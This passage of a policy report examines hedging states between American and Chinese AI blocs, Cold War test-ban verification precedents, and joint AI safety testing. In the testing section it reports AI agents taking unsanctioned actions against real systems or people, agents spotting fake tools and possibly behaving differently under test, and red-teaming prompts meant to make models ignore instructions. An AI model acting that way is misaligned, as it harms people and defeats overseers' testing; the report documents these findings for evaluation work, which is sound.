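Korolev and Kuik are partly describing different things, since Korolev is concerned with how much hedging the great powers will allow and Kuik with how much other states want. The two can change independently, and in 2026 the demand for hedging seems to have grown while Washington's tolerance of it declined. So far, however, the decline is mostly in what American officials say. If Washington expelled Kazakhstan, and Singapore then dropped its interest in WAICO, Korolev's account would look much stronger.

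Hedging may also continue without formal membership. Saudi Arabia's Humain runs a Chinese model on American chips, though the kingdom is not on SESEC's list of WAICO members. If governments come to see membership as too risky, they can let companies and ministries choose the technology instead. Washington would find that kind of hedging harder to notice and much harder to forbid.

If Kuik is right that states hedge against unreliable patrons, the United States undermined its own position that summer when it prepared to ask for exclusive loyalty two months after cutting off friendly countries. China did not have to demand exclusivity. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Associated Press that Beijing has to court other countries because it is still building a coalition, whereas Washington already has a strong network of allies. China is therefore open partly because it is convenient, and it might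 become less tolerant if WAICO grew powerful.

### The case for exclusivity

The best argument for exclusivity is that partners planning joint measures against China need to talk freely. If Pax Silica's members began using it to prepare export controls, they would have to discuss which suppliers are weak, which goods to restrict and when. Advance notice would help Chinese buyers stockpile, as they did before the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect. A government with obligations to both sides might pass on such plans, or the other members might withhold information for fear that it would.

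Some of the two groupings' aims also conflict directly. Pax Silica is meant to reduce dependence on China for minerals and technology, while one of WAICO's functions is to match supply and demand among its members. A Kazakh official could discuss selling minerals to American allies one week and to Chinese factories the next. WAICO also hopes to align its members' technical standards. If members adopted standards that suited Chinese equipment, American companies might find it harder to sell in those countries.

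Protecting technology is a weaker reason. American officials and companies accuse China of large-scale "distillation" (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), which Beijing denies. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, and a country's membership of WAICO doesn't affect whether a Chinese company has that access. The arrangements with G42 in the United Arab Emirates protect technology more directly, through monitoring and rules about who may use the chips.

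Whether a state can join both groupings depends largely on what Pax Silica becomes. It currently offers investment opportunities under a non-binding declaration, which hardly requires the discipline of a military alliance. If it became an export-control coalition with secrets to protect, the United States would have good reason to exclude governments that also worked closely with China on the same goods. The United States would then have to persuade Kazakhstan and Singapore to accept much heavier obligations than the ones they signed.

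### What two closed groupings would cost

Exclusivity harms AI safety mainly by leaving fewer places where people from both sides meet, though some would remain. In February 2026 the United States and China both signed the New Delhi Declaration, along with the EU, Britain, Iran and Russia, according to MeriTalk. The declaration is not binding and covers "secure and trusted AI" alongside six other subjects. The United Nations held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, but Magliveras sees no prospect that it will lead to a treaty.

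The Trump administration opposes working through international governing bodies on AI frameworks, but it still discusses real-world harms with allies, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). If American officials avoid the global forums and their partners have to avoid the Chinese forum, a warning about a dangerous model may have to go through ordinary diplomacy. That can work, but it is slower and depends on relations between the two governments at the time.

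If Kazakhstan left one of the two groupings, the world would lose only a potential channel between them, since Kazakhstan has not yet brokered anything between the two and is not known for expertise in AI safety. Singapore would be more valuable in that role because both sides take its technical work seriously, but an exclusivity rule might now keep it out of WAICO.

China's doctrine could limit what a shared forum achieves. In a position paper submitted to a UN meeting on cyber security in July, Beijing argued that countries should respect each other's "digital sovereignty" and choose their own technological paths. Stanciuc describes this as the doctrine underlying WAICO. It suits governments that want to avoid choosing between two powers, but a government could also cite it to refuse inspectors access to a data centre.

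Washington could protect Pax Silica without ruling out all contact with WAICO. It might object to Pax Silica members joining WAICO's work on trade and standards, but allow them to discuss accidents, cyberattacks and other shared dangers there. According to SESEC, WAICO's council can grant observer status to non-member states, so Singapore or Japan could attend such discussions without joining. The State Department would only have to make clear that it does not regard attending as an observer as substantive engagement.

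## When did states between the blocs help or obstruct nuclear arms control?

States between the Cold War blocs helped nuclear arms control mainly by working out how to verify a treaty before anyone was ready to sign it, and by improving the terms of treaties that Washington and Moscow already wanted. They rarely secured an agreement when either power was unwilling, and states that wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons sometimes obstructed arms control.

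The American and Chinese AI groupings share no forum, but the Cold War blocs created one. In 1960 five NATO states and five Warsaw Pact states tried to negotiate disarmament by themselves, but the Soviet side walked out after three months. According to ADST (2016), which publishes American diplomats' oral histories, the two sides agreed in 1961 to add eight states from outside the alliances. The resulting Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee opened in Geneva on 14 March 1962, though France stayed away. The eight added states were Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt).

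Some of the eight had declined to join either bloc, which is non-alignment rather than hedging. But they had access to both sides, which a hedging state would also need to act as a broker on AI.

### An eight-nation plan for inspection

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958, and they disagreed most about underground tests. An underground explosion can look much like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union expected the inspectors to be spies.

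In 1958 the British proposed a network of 160 to 170 seismic posts on land. Console (2025) reports in *The GSE Story* that the network would have identified 90 percent of earthquakes equivalent to explosions of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have had to investigate the rest, which Soviet experts estimated at 20 a year and American experts at 100.

On 16 April 1962 the eight submitted a joint memorandum, which the committee reproduced in its *Communication Dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen of the Conference* (1962). They suggested the following procedure:

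1. Countries' own observation posts would watch for explosions, with new posts where necessary.
2. A small commission of scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries, would process the data and report anything suspicious.
3. If the commission could not tell what had happened, it would ask the country concerned, which would have to cooperate quickly and fully.
4. The commission would send its assessment to all the parties, and each could then decide what to do about the treaty.

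The eight left it unclear whether a country could refuse a visit. They wrote that every party must supply the facts and, under this obligation, "could invite" the commission to the site. A refusal could be read as either legal or a breach. In either case, the other parties could respond by leaving the treaty.

The Soviet government replied within three days that it would study the proposals as a basis for negotiation. It interpreted them as letting each state decide whether to admit the commission, and said the eight had destroyed the Western "myth" that a ban needed an extensive system of international control.

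The United States was much less pleased with the memorandum. A week earlier, Washington and London had rejected national detection systems because the systems often could not tell natural shocks from artificial ones, according to an *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian. American officials had also come to expect unwelcome ideas from neutral countries. In 1961, the *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy* had warned of a coming Indian resolution for a ban without inspection.

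But rejecting the memorandum outright would have looked bad. The United States submitted written questions about it the next day, and together with Britain accepted it as "one of the bases" for negotiation. In mid-May the American delegation explained its tactics to Washington in the confidential *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, published by the Office of the Historian. The delegation said it had "carefully hedged all discussions of memo" by presenting them as tentative explorations, and had given up no part of the American position. It had also deterred the sponsors from explaining their document by arguing with the Soviet delegation over what the text meant. The delegation worried most that Moscow might turn the memorandum into a draft treaty, which would have forced the Americans to give a real answer.

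The same telegram is also evidence that the eight had some influence. In it, the delegation advised that any new American proposal should be "at least superficially, related to 8-nation proposals". Both powers wanted the approval of neutral governments and adjusted their presentation to get it. But the United States resumed atmospheric testing nine days after the eight appealed for a ban.

### What the 1963 treaty owed to the eight

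A delegate to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament soon complained that the parties were no closer to a treaty than on the opening day, despite the "most useful" memorandum. In August 1962 the United States and Britain moved towards the memorandum's proposals with a new draft for a complete ban. It relied on nationally run stations and included an international scientific commission, but kept compulsory inspections. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three inspections a year. The United States would not accept fewer than seven, so the complete ban failed.

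The treaty that the three powers signed on 5 August 1963 avoids the inspection problem by banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could detect explosions from outside the other's territory. It leaves underground tests legal and provides for no scientific commission or inspectors.

This solution predated the memorandum. In November 1961 the Soviet Union had proposed a ban in the same three environments, with each side using its own instruments to check compliance. The Soviet draft also required a halt to underground tests until the parties agreed on a system of control, a condition Moscow dropped in 1963. Nearly three months before that draft, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had offered a ban on atmospheric tests that required no inspection.

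The non-aligned states took no part when the three powers settled on a partial test ban. Washington began to take the idea much more seriously only after Khrushchev proposed it in a speech in East Berlin in July 1963, according to *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, from the Office of the Historian. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, concluded in Moscow that Khrushchev was ready to sign without the non-aggression pact he had also wanted. The Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet quarrel with China had probably done more to change Moscow's position than anything said in Geneva.

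The eight can claim a smaller contribution. In November 1962 the UN General Assembly endorsed their memorandum as a basis for negotiation. It also recommended that, if the powers could not agree on a complete ban by January, they ban tests in the three environments and suspend underground tests. The resolution made it easier to defend a partial ban as a step neutral states had asked for. But citizens were also pressing their governments over radioactive fallout, and the treaty would very likely have come about without the resolution.

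### How stations tell a bomb from an earthquake

A complete ban still needed a way to identify underground explosions. Seismologists first have to locate the source. Compression waves travel faster through rock than shear waves, so the gap between their arrivals at a station gives the distance to the source. If the waves travel at about 8 and 4.5 kilometres a second, a 60-second gap means the source is 60 ÷ (1/4.5 − 1/8), or roughly 620 kilometres, away. The source lies somewhere on a circle of that radius around the station, and the circles around three stations meet near a single point.

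The seismologists then look for signs that separate explosions from earthquakes:

- *Depth.* Nobody can dig a test shaft more than a few kilometres deep, so a shock that starts 50 kilometres down is an earthquake.
- *First movement.* An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction. Rock that slips along a fault pushes towards some stations and pulls away from others.
- *Surface waves.* An earthquake usually sends stronger slow waves along the Earth's surface than an explosion whose fast waves are equally strong.

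A single station cannot make these checks well. It records the first movement in only one direction, and good depth estimates need stations within about 1,700 kilometres of the source. For most Soviet or American test sites, those stations would have to be in or near the suspected country. Countries therefore learn more by sharing their recordings than by analysing them alone.

A government could still cheat by setting off a small explosion in a large cavity to muffle it, or by hiding a test behind the shaking from a nearby earthquake. The experts who met in Geneva in 1958 had already foreseen the second method (Ringdal, 1987).

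### Twenty years of practice

After a meeting of experts in Geneva in 1973, two Swedish defence researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided that occasional meetings would never produce a working monitoring system. Sweden proposed a permanent group. On 22 July 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference, the successor to the eighteen-nation committee, set up what became known as the Group of Scientific Experts. The group was to specify an international monitoring system but had no power to negotiate a treaty.

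A Swede chaired the group throughout its 20 years, and a Norwegian served as its scientific secretary. The group deliberately mixed countries from the two blocs. A progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1986) lists study groups led jointly by Canada and East Germany, by West Germany and Czechoslovakia, and by Norway and Bulgaria.

The experts divided the data into two levels. Every station would routinely send a few measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength. It would send the full recording only if someone asked about a particular event. This suited the technology of the 1970s, when countries exchanged data by telex over the lines that weather services used. It also let governments take part at first without sharing much.

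| Trial | What stations sent | Where scientists analysed it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 1984 | Measurements only | Up to four experimental centres | The weather network could carry the data, and most procedures worked |
| April–June 1991 | Measurements and full recordings | Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington | The four centres often disagreed about which events had occurred |
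| January 1995–February 2000 | Seismic data, later also sound and radioactivity | One prototype centre in Arlington, Virginia | The centre ran continuously, and its software went to the treaty organisation |

In the second and most revealing trial, 34 countries supplied data from 60 stations for 42 days. According to the experts' report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), only about 40 percent of the events in the final bulletins were reported by all four centres, and 60 percent by at least three. More than half of the recorded signals could not be matched to any event. About half the stations were in or near Europe, so the network picked up many small quarry blasts there but covered Africa and South America poorly.

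Fifteen years after it was founded, the group had also "not yet" addressed how to tell what had caused an event, the most important question for a treaty. It had worked mostly on collecting and exchanging data. Governments could draw their own conclusions from the shared recordings, but the trials did not test whether the network could detect cheating.

In the third trial, which involved over 50 countries, a single centre produced common bulletins covering 99,212 events. Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty ran from 1994 to 1996, so diplomats could write the treaty while this prototype was running. Many of the experts later worked for the treaty organisation in Vienna. Its system now has more than 300 stations, which monitor for explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and sample the air for radioactive material.

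NORSAR, the Norwegian seismic institute that runs some of these stations, says in *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* that no nuclear test could escape detection by the network. That is probably too strong for very small tests. In June 1995 the prototype centre recorded a weak shock near Russia's Arctic test site. The best estimate placed it about 100 kilometres out to sea, but the margin of error was too large to exclude a source on land (Ringdal, 1996, *The seismic event on Novaya Zemlya 13 June 1995*).

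### How India blocked the test ban

India had called for an end to nuclear tests since 1954, but it refused to accept the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. It objected that the treaty set no date for nuclear disarmament and let the established nuclear powers keep improving their weapons without explosions. It also wanted to keep the option to test. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva works by consensus, so India's refusal blocked the treaty there. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority.

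The negotiators had given India a second way to block the test ban treaty, which takes effect only when 44 named states with nuclear reactors, including India, have all ratified it. Any one of these states can therefore keep it from taking effect. India has not ratified it, nor have the United States and China, which both signed it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks.

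Smaller states have tried to win the ratifications that the nuclear test-ban treaty still needs. Their efforts include a letter from Norway and Panama regretting Russia's decision and a buffet dinner at the Norwegian residence in Vienna for the states that have yet to ratify (CTBTO, 2025). None of this has brought the treaty into force. The monitoring stations already operate, but the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation, cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect.

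### An offer to watch the test sites

In the mid-1980s, while the seismologists were still analysing their first trial, Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania formed the Six-Nation Initiative to press more directly for nuclear disarmament. Greece belonged to NATO, so the six were not all outside the blocs. After the Soviet Union unilaterally stopped nuclear testing in August 1985, the six urged the United States to do the same.

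At Ixtapa in Mexico on 7 August 1986, the six countries offered to monitor a joint US-Soviet halt to nuclear testing. According to the United Nations' *Lettre datée du 14 août 1986, adressée au Secrétaire général* (1986), they would place five to eight linked portable stations around each of the three main test sites, in Nevada, at Semipalatinsk and on Novaya Zemlya, and run them for an initial year. They expected to detect explosions there of a few kilotons, or even a few tonnes. They would also post observers at 20 to 30 existing stations elsewhere in each country to check that the operators used the instruments properly and reported everything. They also offered to help inspect large chemical explosions, which could be mistaken for nuclear tests.

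The six had given a good answer to the question of how to verify a halt, but the Reagan administration did not want a halt. It held that the United States needed to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence. Peace Magazine's *Recent Months in Review* had already observed that American officials were relying less and less on verification in their arguments against a halt. The magazine sympathised with the peace movement, but its observation fits the outcome, since Washington still opposed a halt after the six had removed the verification objection.

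The Soviet Union did not need the six very much either. Eleven days after the offer, Mikhail Gorbachev extended the Soviet testing halt until 1 January 1987 and challenged Reagan to sign a test ban at a summit, the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986) reported. Soviet officials preparing for the Reykjavik summit that autumn drew up options for a joint moratorium with the United States. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American organisation, had arranged with Soviet scientists to put seismic instruments near Semipalatinsk. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

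### What states got for giving up the bomb

States between the blocs had more leverage when the United States and the Soviet Union needed something from them. The two powers could stop their own nuclear tests without Mexico's help, but they could not stop the spread of nuclear weapons unless other countries agreed not to build them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its civilian nuclear material. In return, members have a right to peaceful nuclear technology. All parties must negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race and achieve disarmament.

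The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but other states changed it. The identical drafts the two powers presented to the eighteen-nation committee in August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico and others pressed for a binding article on disarmament, and the two powers accepted one. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, notes that governments commonly understood this article to promise a complete test ban. Non-nuclear states also obtained regular review conferences and an initial term of 25 years instead of an unlimited one.

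Non-nuclear states did not get a date for disarmament or a binding promise of protection against nuclear attack in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article VI requires negotiations on disarmament but sets no deadline for them to succeed, so the nuclear powers could comply for decades without giving up their weapons. Non-nuclear states accepted much deeper obligations than the nuclear powers did.

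India stayed out of the treaty largely for that reason. China had exploded its first bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. In 1967 an Indian envoy sought security assurances from both Washington and Moscow, much as a hedging state would, but got no firm commitment from either. India then objected that the treaty barred other states from acquiring nuclear weapons while letting five states, including China, keep theirs. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, which it described as peaceful.

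Sweden took the opposite decision after keeping its options open for about a decade. Its defence researchers had studied how to build a bomb since the 1940s and were close to being able to by the late 1950s. The governing Social Democrats were divided, so the government put off the decision and let much of the research continue, a policy it called freedom of action. Sweden still had this policy when its delegates signed the eight-nation appeal for a test ban in April 1962.

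During the 1960s, Swedish commanders concluded that a nuclear bomb would take money from the aircraft and other conventional forces they needed more. Many also expected the United States to help defend Sweden in a war. Sweden had already restricted some sales to the East to satisfy CoCom, the Western export-control committee, so its neutrality somewhat favoured the West. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1968 and soon closed down what was left of its nuclear weapons programme. By then it had largely decided against the bomb, and the treaty made that decision harder to reverse.

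### Two kinds of hedging

Sweden's freedom of action was an example of nuclear hedging, which means keeping the capacity to build a bomb fairly quickly without building one. This is different from hedging between powers, which concerns whose side a state takes, and a state can do one without the other. Japan is firmly allied with the United States but has tonnes of separated plutonium and the industry to use it. A non-aligned state with no nuclear industry can hedge between powers but can't build a bomb quickly.

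A government that doubts its protector may seek either a second partner or a nuclear weapon of its own. India sought protection in 1967 before it pursued a weapon.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty permits much nuclear hedging. A member may enrich uranium or extract plutonium under inspection, and may leave on three months' notice. A member can therefore comply fully and still be only months from a bomb. Its neighbours know this, and many governments hesitated to join before their rivals did.

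The Soviet Union worried most about West Germany and insisted that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rule out West German control of nuclear weapons. West Germany and its neighbours feared that international inspectors would steal industrial secrets, so they negotiated a role for Europe's own inspectorate. West Germany did not ratify the treaty until 1975. Japan wanted terms as good as the Europeans' and ratified in 1976. Egypt signed in 1968 but waited until 1981 to ratify because Israel had stayed out. Pakistan would not join without India.

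India, West Germany and Japan could not block the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by declining to ratify it, because it needed ratification only by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 other states. It took effect in 1970 without them. If it had required ratification by 44 named states, as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later did, it would probably still not be in force.

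Argentina and Brazil resolved their mutual suspicion without much help from the great powers. Both had kept open the option of building a bomb and stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1991 they created a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear sites. Both joined the treaty later in the decade.

### Did the intermediaries change anything?

Mediation in 1962 and 1986 had little effect because one of the two powers did not want the proposed agreement. In 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to destroy a class of missiles and admit each other's inspectors, without any intermediary drafting the terms. Moscow had rejected compulsory inspection for most of the previous 30 years despite many proposals from neutral states. These cases suggest that intermediaries are neither necessary nor sufficient for a deal.

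States between the blocs could still affect the content and speed of arms control. Non-nuclear states got a disarmament article into the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union had left out of their drafts. The Group of Scientific Experts may have saved the negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty several years. The political opportunity was short (the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999), and the negotiators might well have missed it if they had needed to design a monitoring network from scratch in 1994.

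VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) goes further, claiming that the group kept the idea of a test ban alive when it had little political support. VERTIC, a London organisation that promotes verification, describes the group as the only ongoing multilateral dialogue on disarmament during the Cold War, which overlooks the chemical weapons talks in the same conference. Much of the other praise comes from members of the group, including Console, Ringdal and Dahlman, who know its history best but have a reason to value it.

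The great powers also limited what the group could do. In 1986 some delegations insisted that its work was "organically linked" to progress on a treaty, while others considered this outside a technical group's responsibilities. The Soviet Union proposed a wider exchange of full recordings only in August 1986, when Gorbachev was campaigning for a test ban.

The United States and its allies also deserve credit. Sweden proposed and led the group, but the United States hosted the prototype centre, and allies such as Norway and Canada did much of the technical work. PRIO reports that when researchers compared NORSAR's records with American and Soviet test records after the Cold War, they found that the Norwegian array had recorded every test. The United States had paid for that array and could therefore have detected most Soviet tests without help from neutral states. The group gave other countries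 data they could check for themselves, and Moscow did not have to take Washington's word for what the instruments had recorded.

### What carries over to AI

Earthquake waves cross borders whether or not a government wants them to, but a training run sends out no comparable signal. A satellite can photograph a large data centre and measure some of its heat, but the images and heat readings don't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Someone can also copy a finished model onto a disk without leaving a trace outsiders could detect.

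Checking an AI agreement would therefore depend much more on consent. The closest precedent is the Six-Nation Initiative's plan to put observers inside national monitoring stations. Observers in a data centre could similarly check that its operators recorded all large computing jobs. Neutral observers would be useful because each power would distrust observers sent by the other. But the dispute of 1962 would return, because a government that fears spies will want the right to refuse a visit, and its rival will want to know what a refusal means.

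The seismologists' two levels of data would suit AI monitoring well. A data centre could routinely report how many chips it used and for how long, and hand over detailed records only when that summary looked suspicious. Companies would resist sharing the detailed records more than seismologists did, because those records are more likely to contain trade secrets than seismic recordings are.

AI experts from both sides could also build and test monitoring tools before their governments want an agreement, as Dahlman's group did, but they would have to work much faster. The Swedish initiative took eight years to reach its first large trial, and the physics of earthquakes stayed the same throughout. AI developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a reporting threshold based on computing power that covers every dangerous model one year may miss some the next.

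Keeping open the option to build is probably easier with AI than it was with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and reactor fuel is enriched well below the level that weapon designers prefer. The chips that serve a country's hospitals and banks could also train a frontier model, with no physical change to measure. A government could sign an AI agreement, keep its promise and remain able to break it within weeks. Its rivals would know this, as Egypt and Pakistan did about their neighbours, and they might wait for each other to join first.

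## Do hedging states strengthen shared testing of AI models?

Hedging states have improved the shared testing of AI models by contributing languages, test tasks and engineers. Singapore has run more of the published joint tests than the United States. But there is no public case of American and Chinese authorities accepting the same method or result because a third state hosted the test, which is what a successful broker would achieve.

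To test a model together, states need access to it, a common method, staff they trust, and a use for the results. Trusted staff matter partly because testing can do harm. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recorded 19 cases, across ten test runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. An agent is a model that can use tools such as a web browser, so testers have to contain it as well as question it.

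### A network that dropped "safety" from its name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Most of the members are American allies. China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have never joined.

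Several official names soon dropped the word "safety". Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British minister for AI presented the network's work as a way to build trust so that people would adopt the technology.

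A more technical purpose might have made the network easier for cautious governments to join, but the network still had the same ten members in July 2026. The change may have mattered more for keeping the United States involved. CAISI hosted the December meeting, although it had not taken part in the network's most recent joint test. CAISI also promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, in a statement from NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses it.

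In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on common methods. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to define what they want to measure, check whether an existing test measures it, and compare automated grades with human judgements on a sample. It draws heavily on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2, so the United States has strongly influenced the common method even while taking a smaller part in the testing.

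The guidance leaves out much of what matters most for safety. It mainly covers tests of what a model can do that software can grade. It excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model would help someone carry out a dangerous task, and the interpretation of results. Two institutes could follow it and still disagree about whether a model was safe to release.

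UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will next work on guidance, paying particular attention to AI agents. It also describes papers from three members. Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete AI products instead of bare models, France's about testing with few resources, and Canada's about what evaluators should publish. Canada's institute wants evaluators to be open about their methods but withhold material that could help an attacker, such as data on biological weapons.

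### What the joint tests found

The network has published three joint tests, all from its first nine months. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later test as of October 2026.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Language test, February 2025 | Agent test, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking; names withheld |
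| Languages | 14, in one of three benchmarks | 10 | 9, for fraud and data leaks |
| Who ran models | Britain, Singapore, US | Singapore and Britain, with Australia and Japan | Singapore and Britain, with Australia, the EU, France and South Korea |
| Largest disagreement | 9.4 points between the British and American scores in reading | 18.9% of automated grades differed from human ones in Japanese | Up to 41% of automated grades differed from human ones |

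Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that American, British and Singaporean engineers tested the same model on the same primary-school arithmetic problems and got scores of 96.4, 94.8 and 89.9 percent, respectively. The teams shared their code, read through the model's answers together, and traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer from the text and how much they let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent.

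On a reading test, the American team got a score of 82.7, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the British team 73.3, on a measure that combines precision with completeness. None of the teams had made a mistake, so debugging could not close the gap. They had measured slightly different things. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving its instructions, so its score was closer to the model's best performance, while the other scores were closer to what an ordinary user might get. A government that saw only one of these scores would not know how much it depended on the testers' choices.

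For the language test, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts that tried to get the models to reveal private information, help with crimes, breach copyright or ignore their instructions. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages and used another language model to grade the answers. Human reviewers then checked the grades. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 percent of the time on average and the other 73.7 percent. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though both models protected privacy worse in English than in several other languages.

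The automated grader often accepted an answer because it began with a warning. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model advised caution and then explained what the test would need. The grader approved the answer, but the human reviewer rejected it because it helped the user invade the man's privacy.

The agent test used 156 tasks in each language to see whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive data. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 percent for one model and 23 percent for the other. These rates partly reflect incompetence, because an agent could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or using a tool wrongly. In English, about 30 percent of harmless tasks went wrong in execution. Some agents also identified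 the tools as fake, so they may behave differently with real ones.

Britain led a separate set of hacking tasks to find out which details of a test affect the score. The choice of benchmark made the most difference, while changing the agent's instructions or removing individual tools had no significant effect. But in the pilot, differences in instructions had probably moved the reading scores by several points. Testers therefore can't assume that a detail that doesn't matter in one kind of test won't matter in another.

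### What middle powers add

Britain and the United States have plenty of engineers but could not have done the language work alone. Singapore's reviewers noticed that a request to "forge" someone's handwriting had become a request to "copy" it in Malay, which sounds innocent. A Canadian reviewer noted that the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired in Canada, so asking for the full text there was not an attempt at piracy. The reviewer for Telugu, a language of southern India, marked many answers as harmless only because they were irrelevant to the question. An English-speaking laboratory that relied on an automated grader could easily have reported those answers as evidence of good safeguards.

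Kenya contributed ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation to the agent test. South Korea repeated the test with models of different sizes and found that larger ones were generally safer, with one exception. It also found that changing how randomly a model chooses its words made no significant difference. France tried a different model and rewrote the instructions for the automated grader, which had been classifying tasks the testers had already classified.

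However, not all the members that contributed in this way were hedging. Canada, Australia and Japan did much the same work as Singapore and Kenya. Many scholars call Singapore a hedger, though Haacke does not. Singapore was useful more because of its engineers and its free testing software, Moonshot, than because of its position between Washington and Beijing. So far the network has mostly shown that including more countries helps.

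The network has also tested the languages of countries that are not members. In the language test, Australia reviewed the Mandarin answers and Canada reviewed the Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu ones, though only one native speaker checked the Telugu. In the agent test, automated graders disagreed with humans most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and no Indian institute took part. India's membership would bring more reviewers for Telugu and Hindi.

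Members do not have equal control over the tests. Adan and colleagues coded every institute's role in the three exercises and found that the leaders also ran the models, while Canada and Kenya had no documented runs of their own. Singapore ran Kenya's fraud tasks and scored them by its own rules. The public reports do not say how the institutes agreed on this division of labour, so Kenya may have preferred it. But a Kenyan official who doubted a result might not have been able to repeat the test. Adan and colleagues recommend giving each participant direct access to the models and letting it lead at least one part of the exercise.

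Control over resources also affected independence in the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied. African researchers who designed a test but depended on others for computing power or access to models had at most partial independence. One group had tested OpenAI's models with free credits from OpenAI, and several of its members worked for the company. OpenAI could have ended the work by withdrawing the credits, although these ties do not show that the results were biased.

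### Has any state brokered a common result?

If Tran is right that a capable state with ties to both the United States and China can certify AI systems for them, Singapore should be the best example. It belongs to NAAIMES and Pax Silica, and has said it is considering joining WAICO. In 2023, its regulator and NIST mapped Singapore's testing framework onto the American one so that a company could use much of the same evidence for both. Singapore also holds official talks with China on digital policy. But neither relationship has led to a test result that both powers recognise.

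Singapore's Red Teaming Challenge came somewhat closer in 2026. In red teaming, people try to make a system misbehave so that its developers can fix it. Participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries looked for data leaks in AI applications, according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) lists Concordia AI from China, the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and Indonesia's national research agency among the partner institutes. These institutes found that protections were inconsistent and often weaker in regional languages.

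Concordia AI is a private organisation, so its participation does not commit the Chinese government to anything, and there is no sign that CAISI has adopted the challenge's method or findings. The event does show that Singapore can get Chinese, Indian and Southeast Asian testers to work on the same problem, which NAAIMES has not done. The evidence of brokerage would be much stronger if CAISI and a Chinese state laboratory had tested the same model there and published a joint report.

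The Singapore Consensus, the list of research priorities that scientists first drew up in 2025, involves less practical cooperation than the challenge, because scientists from both powers can agree that a problem deserves research without accepting each other's measurements of it. Its 2026 edition adds a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, according to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* (2026).

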